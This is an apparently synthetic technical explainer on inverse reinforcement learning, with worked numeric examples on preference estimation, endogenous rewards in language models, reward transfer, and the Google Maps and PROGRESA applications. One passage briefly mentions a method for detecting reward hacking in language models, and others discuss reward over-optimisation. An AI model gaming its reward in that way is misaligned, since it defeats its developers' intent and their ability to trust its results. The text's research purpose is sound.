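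One way to estimate how often annotators would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference policy is to use a preference model's predictions. Another is to reweight the recorded votes, counting an answer more heavily if the new policy gives it more often than the reference policy did. The *doubly robust* estimate starts with the preference model's prediction and adds the reweighted difference between the actual votes and the predicted ones.

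Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Ninety per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and the new policy always gives A. Half of the new policy's comparisons with the reference policy are between A and A, which count as ties, so its true win rate is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70 per cent. The table shows what each method estimates from unlimited data.

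| Mistake | Preference model only | Reweighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Preference for A put at 60%, not 90% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Reference probability of A put at 40%, not 50% | 70% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Both | 55% | 87.5% | 73.75% |

When both inputs are wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate is the product of their errors. Here the preference model's estimate is 15 points too low and the weights are 25% too high, so the doubly robust estimate is off by 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points. The orthogonal estimators described earlier behave similarly.

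Xu and colleagues confirmed the property on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. The estimate became accurate even when they replaced the preference model with random numbers, or the reference policy with a model not trained on the task, as long as the other input was right. When both were wrong, the estimate hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

They also trained language models to maximise the estimated win rate. On a summarisation task with a wrong reference policy, their method, using a Bradley–Terry preference model, beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5 to 98.5 per cent of comparisons. On a dialogue task where the Bradley–Terry model probably fits poorly, the same version won 57 per cent of comparisons against the standard approach and was about level with DPO. GPT-4o judged the answers on both tasks, so the results reflect its preferences rather than people's.

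The guarantee requires a limit on how many times more likely any answer is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Long answers easily exceed a reasonable limit. If a new policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 5 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times more likely. Xu and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which brings back some bias.

The method also leaves open whose preferences count. It estimates a win rate, and in the college example, a chatbot that left out the grant would still win 80 per cent of comparisons against one that mentioned it.

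### A reward from next-token probabilities

It may even be possible to do without annotators. A language model learns to predict the next token in text that people have written, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the trained model as an estimate of the writers' policy and invert it. With no discounting and the noise set to 1, their *endogenous reward* for a token is

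r(s, a) = ln π̂(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. They calculate V from the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. However, adding the same number to all the logits in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine V. The rewards of individual tokens are therefore partly arbitrary. Over a complete answer, the V terms cancel except for the prompt's, and the total reward is ln π̂(answer | prompt) plus a constant. Comparisons between complete answers thus avoid the problem.

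Errors in the token probabilities still add up over the answer. Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 2.20, so that A should win 90 per cent of comparisons. The model is right about B but underestimates the probability of every token of A by 5 per cent. Each token then lowers A's reward by 0.051. If A has 10 tokens, the gap falls to 1.68 and A's predicted share to 84 per cent. If A has 100 tokens, the gap becomes −2.93 and the share falls to 5 per cent. Independent errors in both directions would largely cancel, giving a typical total of about 0.5 for 100 tokens instead of 5.1.

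Li and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted share is at most Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For the 10-token answer, the bound is 26 percentage points and the actual error is 6. For the 100-token answer, the bound is 256 points, which is useless because a share can't be off by more than 100. A useful bound at that length requires ε to be below 0.02. Such a small ε is implausible for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are very unlikely in any given context. Estimating a probability of one in a million as one in 100,000 is already an error of 2.3 in log-probability.

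Li and colleagues' second theorem covers a model retrained by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. The upper bound on the true reward lost, compared with the human writers, grows in proportion to H²ε for the original model and Hε for the retrained one. A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller loss, so the theorem does not prove that reinforcement learning is effective for language models, as Li and colleagues claim. Because ε caps the error on every token, a standard argument also tightens the original model's bound to H^1.5 × ε/2.

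Retraining can do harm because it turns a model's slight preference into a certainty, whether or not that preference is right, as a one-token example shows. Suppose tea is worth 0.2 more than coffee, so softmax choosers name tea 55 per cent of the time, but a model trained on their choices learns to name it only 48 per cent of the time. If that model is retrained to maximise its own log-probability, it always names coffee, the worse drink. If it had instead learned 52 per cent, the retrained model would always name tea and do better than the people it learned from.

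The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better answer in 70.2 per cent of pairs on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four trained reward models. It did much better than the trained models on chat, at 84.7 per cent against at most 71.2, but worse than the best of them on mathematics, code and safety. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, so its probabilities reflect more than the prediction of human text, which weakens this support for the theory.

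Li and colleagues also retrained the mathematics language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own reward, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. In their printed example, the original model's answer gradually turns into nonsense, while the retrained model gives a short solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier answers.

The inferred reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. It agreed with academic preferences 77 per cent of the time with an academic prompt, but only 30 per cent with an entertainment prompt. Li and colleagues see this as a useful form of control, but it also means that the model has no single reward that represents what people want.

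The behavioural model is doubtful as well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the derivation assumes the training text is a near-optimal demonstration. A misconception that appears more often than its correction therefore gets a higher reward. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model could reinforce its own biases in this way.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied several rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers, and found that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and when it fell depended mainly on the starting model. Training on small datasets avoided this collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that such rewards are informative only if the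 model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and tends to be more confident when it is correct.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in creative writing, where the text became more formulaic. Without a bonus for randomness, the best policy under a log-probability reward always picks the most likely token. The paper's correction gives extra reward to tokens that became more likely when the model was trained on good writing, with less weight on tokens that are already very likely. In tests scored by other language models, one model got 83.1 on long-form writing before reinforcement learning, 84.5 with a plain log-probability reward and 86.3 with the correction. On story continuation, the plain reward lowered the score from 85.8 to 84.7, while the correction raised it to 86.4.

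Inverse reinforcement learning can also be part of the original training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds a temporal-difference term to next-token prediction, so that the model learns from whole sequences instead of treating each token separately. The method yields a reward along with the policy.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

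Researchers can also try to infer what goal a trained language model has learned. If they have access to its weights, they can calculate the probability of any token in any context, so they know the policy exactly and don't introduce error by estimating it. They still have to estimate the policy if they see only the model's answers.

Partial identification and misspecification remain in either case. If developers trained the model with a known β and reference policy, and training reached the optimum, then β ln(π/π_ref) recovers their reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Training usually stops before the optimum. Suppose the developers' reward favours A over B by 2.20 and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the log-odds of A against B would be 22 higher than under the reference policy. If training stops when they have risen by only 5, an observer who applies the formula infers a reward gap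 of 0.5. Assuming that training reached the optimum is the same mistake as assuming that an agent that is still learning has a settled policy.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) looks for a reward that scores the outputs of models trained on human feedback above the alternatives. It penalises candidate rewards especially heavily if they rank toxic text above non-toxic text. Because this penalty builds in an assumption about what the training encouraged, the method is better suited to checking for a suspected goal than to discovering an unexpected one. *IR³* (2026) applies a contrastive form of inverse reinforcement learning to the harder task of detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended.

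Another option is to restrict the reward to a few quantities that people can interpret. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses models of how people infer one another's goals from what they say and do. This narrows the set of possible rewards, but it assumes that a model of human speakers also describes a language model. If the cognitive model is flexible enough to fit any policy, a good fit would not confirm that assumption or show that the language model has a goal.

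## What happens when the inferred reward is used in a new setting?

Suppose the person who works or rests each morning buys a better mattress and now wakes up fresh whatever they did the day before. Three rewards explained this person's old behaviour equally well. The table shows what each implies for the new routine.

| Reward inferred from old behaviour | Working minus resting when fresh | Predicted probability of working | Better action |
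|---|---|---|---|
| ln π as reward | 1.39 | 0.80 | Work |
| Resting always worth 0 | 2.51 | 0.93 | Work |
| Resting worth 3 when tired, 0 when fresh | −0.19 | 0.45 | Rest |

According to the last reward, the person worked on fresh mornings for the pleasure of resting afterwards. In the new setting they are no longer tired in the morning, so that reason is gone. If resting is really always worth 0, an assistant that planned with the last reward would reduce the person's reward by 2.51 a day. With ln π as the reward, every state has a soft value of zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so an agent repeats the old policy in any environment, which makes inferring this reward no better than copying the policy.

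### A small average error and a large loss

An inferred reward can also fail in a new setting because it is wrong about states or actions that were rare in the old one. Suppose drivers in a town reach a certain fork on one trip in 100. The main road has a reward of 0 and a farm track has a reward of −4.6, so softmax drivers who reach the fork take the track about 1 per cent of the time. The observer infers a reward of 0.4 for the track, perhaps because the track is short and the model has learned from other roads that people like short ones. This is an error of 5, but only one recorded trip in 10,000 uses the track, so the average error per trip is 0.0005. The wrong reward also raises the log loss by less than 0.01 per trip, which is easy to miss.

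After a bridge closes, every trip passes through the fork. A navigation app that picks the route with the highest inferred reward sends everyone down the track. Each trip loses 4.6 in true reward, about 9,000 times the average error.

A low average error does guarantee a small loss if it is low enough for the rarest action. Let ε be the average absolute error in the reward over the old data, and let q be the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair makes up. The error for a single pair is then at most ε/q, and for a single choice between two actions

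true reward lost ≤ ε/q

Here q is 1/10,000, so keeping the loss below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00001. If the app makes a sequence of choices and knows the new transition probabilities, the bound becomes 2ε/[q(1 − γ)], which is 20 times ε/q when γ is 0.9. The guarantee is weakest for data from skilled agents, because they seldom take bad actions and this makes q small. If some action never appears in the data, q is zero and there is no guarantee.

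### How optimisation finds the mistakes

Errors that average zero can still cause losses, because an optimiser picks the option that looks best, which tends to be one whose reward was overestimated. Suppose the observer knows the reward of a busy main road exactly. Some little-used tracks are each worth 1 less than the road, and the errors in their inferred rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single track has a 16 per cent chance of looking better than the road. The chance that at least one track does is 82 per cent with ten tracks and almost 100 per cent with 99. On average, the best-looking of the 99 tracks appears about 1.5 better than the road, although it is actually 1 worse. This is called *over-optimisation*. Giving the app more routes to search makes the result worse unless the estimates also improve.

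Underestimates do less harm as long as the observer judges at least one good option correctly. If the observer lowers the inferred reward of all 99 tracks by 3, the estimates become much less accurate, but the app now picks a track only about 0.3 per cent of the time. This is why Zhao and colleagues require an estimate that never exceeds the true reward and is accurate along some near-optimal policy. If its value under that policy is off by at most ε₁, the policy is within ε₂ of the best possible, and the optimiser gets within ε₃ of the highest inferred value, the true reward lost is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. The accuracy condition would fail if one of the tracks were actually the best route, and the app's caution would keep the error from being discovered. Zhao and colleagues extend their guarantees to a new environment only if it is similar enough to the old one.

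A new agent can expose mistakes in a learned reward even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that reusing a learned reward to train a policy from a random start can fail. Most earlier work had judged learned rewards by the final performance of agents trained alongside them. Such training corrects the reward mainly in the situations that the agent reaches, so a new agent that explores differently can run into uncorrected errors.

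### A robot that loses the use of two legs

Fu and colleagues used the four-legged robot that learned to crawl in an early test of transfer. They inferred a reward from the simulated robot, called an ant, as it ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The table shows the average scores over five runs.

| What the researchers carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
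|---|---|
| Policy trained by imitation | −58.8 |
| Reward from an earlier adversarial method, state and action | −44.8 |
| Reward from an earlier adversarial method, state only | −43.4 |
| Reward from their method, state only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The ant that learned to crawl using the new method's state-only reward scored only 41 per cent as much as one trained on the true reward. The imitation policy had been almost optimal for the intact ant, but the imitation method produces no usable reward, so comparing it with the new method shows the advantage of retraining over copying. The comparison with the earlier adversarial method is better evidence of the reward's quality, although that method also performed poorly on the intact ant.

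Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of shaping in a smaller test, using random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. When they let the inferred reward depend only on the state, their method recovered the true reward, and the resulting policy was optimal after they changed the transition probabilities. When they let the reward depend on the action as well, the method learned something close to ln π, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random in the new environment.

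Assuming that the reward depends on the current state alone helps only if the assumption is true. On Half-Cheetah, a benchmark with a simulated running robot, the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the state-only version scored 892 when the environment stayed the same. The true reward in this benchmark probably depends on more than the current state.

Fu and colleagues also prove that the inferred reward works in every environment with the same states and actions if three conditions hold. The true and inferred rewards must both depend only on the state, the inferred reward must produce exactly the right softmax policy in the old environment, and all states must be linked in the old environment. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

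The proof rules out shaping. A shaping term subtracts the discounted value of c in the next state, so it normally depends on the action. For it to depend only on the current state, c must be the same for every state the agent could reach next. Because the states are linked, c must then be the same everywhere, so the shaping term is just a constant.

This argument works when transitions are deterministic. Fu and colleagues state the theorem without that condition, but it can fail when transitions are random. Suppose a person is equally likely to wake up fresh or tired whatever they do. The two states are linked, but every state-only reward gives the same policy because actions don't affect which state comes next. An observer therefore can't tell from the person's behaviour which state they prefer, and could guess wrong and give bad advice once actions begin to matter. Rawat and Rust describe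 the result as requiring deterministic transitions and point out that economic applications rarely meet its conditions, because what people pay or gain usually depends on what they do.

### Solving the old and new problems together

Even with the right anchor, an observer has to estimate the reward from old data and then find a good policy for the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. The modular approach estimates the reward first and then treats it as known. The coupled approach solves the equations for both environments as one system. With unlimited data and exact solutions, both give the same answer.

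They differ when the first problem is not solved exactly. In the work-and-rest example, with resting as the anchor, GenPQR's second step estimates the Q-function of someone who always rests and receives ln π as the reward. On fresh mornings, this Q-function is −16.09 for resting and −13.58 for working, so the reward for working is the difference, 2.51. Suppose the fit is imperfect and gives −15.59 for resting when fresh. The modular approach then uses a reward of 2.01 in the new environment, which includes the full error of 0.5.

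The imperfect fit shows up as a gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which is 0.05 for resting when fresh. Since resting leads to another fresh morning, dividing this gap by 1 − 0.9 gives the error of 0.5, and adding this back restores the reward of 2.51. Hao and colleagues prove that, close to the right answer, the coupled approach implicitly makes this kind of correction. The mismatch left over from the first problem therefore has no first-order effect on the Q-function for the new environment.

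Errors in the transition probabilities of either environment still have a first-order effect, and so does an error in the estimated policy unless the observer corrects for it separately. If the observer estimates the probability of resting when fresh as 0.1 instead of 0.2, the Bellman equation still balances because it contains the same wrong probability, so the coupled approach has no mismatch to correct. The main analysis by Hao and colleagues treats the expert's policy as known, and an extension covers a policy learned from demonstrations.

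Hao and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee bounds the squared error in the Q-function by terms that shrink like 1/√n, so halving the bound on the error itself takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The old data must also cover the states and actions that the best policy for the new environment would often reach. They note that the coupled approach isn't better in every finite sample, because it solves a larger estimation problem.

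They tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The new environment had different transition probabilities, discounting and noise. Demonstrations were scarce, with 2,500 treatment episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one. The table gives averages over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each. The value error is the mean squared error in the estimated value of each patient state, and the noise level is relative to that in the old environment.

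| Noise level in new environment | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled | Value error, modular | Value error, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.38 | 6.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.77 | 6.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.60 | 2.87 |

The coupled approach cut the value error by 87 to 92 per cent but regret by only 1 to 4 per cent. This may be partly because an error shared by all treatments in a given state changes the forecast but not which treatment looks best. Based on these results, the coupled approach would greatly help a hospital predict how well patients would do, but would help it very little in choosing treatments.

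A third method started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction to it. At the lowest noise level, its mean squared error in the reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular approach. Yet its regret at that noise level was 0.168, the same as for the coupled approach. So a reward that is more accurate on the old data doesn't always lead to better decisions in the new environment.

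### Route preferences in Google Maps

In real applications, researchers have no true reward to compare with the inferred one, so they test its predictions instead. In the largest published example, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred route preferences on a road network with about 200 million states and tested them on 10 million trips not used for training. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

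For driving worldwide, the inferred reward raised the share of exact matches to 49.6 per cent, from 42.8 per cent with a formula that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the share rose from about 45 to 56 per cent in the test cities. The reported improvements of 16 and 24 per cent are relative increases.

This is good evidence that the reward predicts routes for new trips on familiar roads. It is weaker evidence about new conditions, because the training and test trips came from the same two weeks. The drivers were also using the app's navigation. Some presumably took a route because the app suggested it, so matching their routes would partly mean matching the app's earlier advice.

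Much of the gain came from rewards for individual stretches of road, from which the observer can learn nothing about a road that isn't built yet. In the test cities, a neural network that used general features such as distance, speed limit and road type matched 46.3 per cent of car trips. Adding a separate reward for each stretch of road raised this to 50.3 per cent. Models trained on one region also did worse in others. Barnes and colleagues take this as a sign of local preferences, but the models may also have learned local features of the roads and the map.

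They found a clear case of the latter in Nottingham. The map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, which gave the road a large penalty. Drivers used it anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch to offset the mistake. This improved the recommendations, although drivers need not have any preference for gated roads. If someone corrected the map but kept the learned reward, the model would overrate the road, and the app could send people there unnecessarily.

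The test also does little to show which behavioural model is right. With the same form of reward, three models of how drivers plan matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent of car trips in the test cities. Barnes and colleagues say their method will inevitably learn some rewards that do not reflect what users really want.

### Predicting the results of field experiments

Predicting how people respond to an experiment that changes their circumstances is a harder test of a model than predicting more of the same behaviour. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used a randomised trial of PROGRESA, a programme that paid families to keep their children in school. They modelled parents' decisions about having children and sending them to school. According to the working-paper version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*,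 they estimated the model only on families who had not yet received a subsidy or were in the control group.

The model could still predict the effect of a subsidy because parents already faced a similar trade-off. A child at school gives up wages, and those wages differed between communities. A payment for attending school reduces what the family loses, much as a lower child wage would. Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects were similar to the experimental ones. They then used the model to design a different payment schedule, which they predicted would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment did not test that schedule.

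The match supports the model's account of how parents trade money against schooling, and the assumption that this trade-off stays the same when the money comes from the government. It is much weaker evidence about the anchor. As with the bonus for working when tired, every reward that fits the old behaviour predicts the same response to a payment of known value. A model could therefore predict the experiment correctly and still be wrong about how much parents value having a child at home. That error would matter if a later programme changed the consequences of schooling, for example by improving children's job prospects, or if the government wanted to know how much better off the families were.

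Rawat and Rust report a similar success by Lee and colleagues, whose model of serial fiction readers, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how the treatment group in a field experiment would change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues also used the model to compare ways of charging, and concluded that a platform can earn more by making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones, since the free episodes keep people reading. The experiment supports using the model to predict reading and spending. It can't show whether readers who pay for one more episode are glad they did, because a model that treats a compulsive habit as enjoyment could predict the same purchases.
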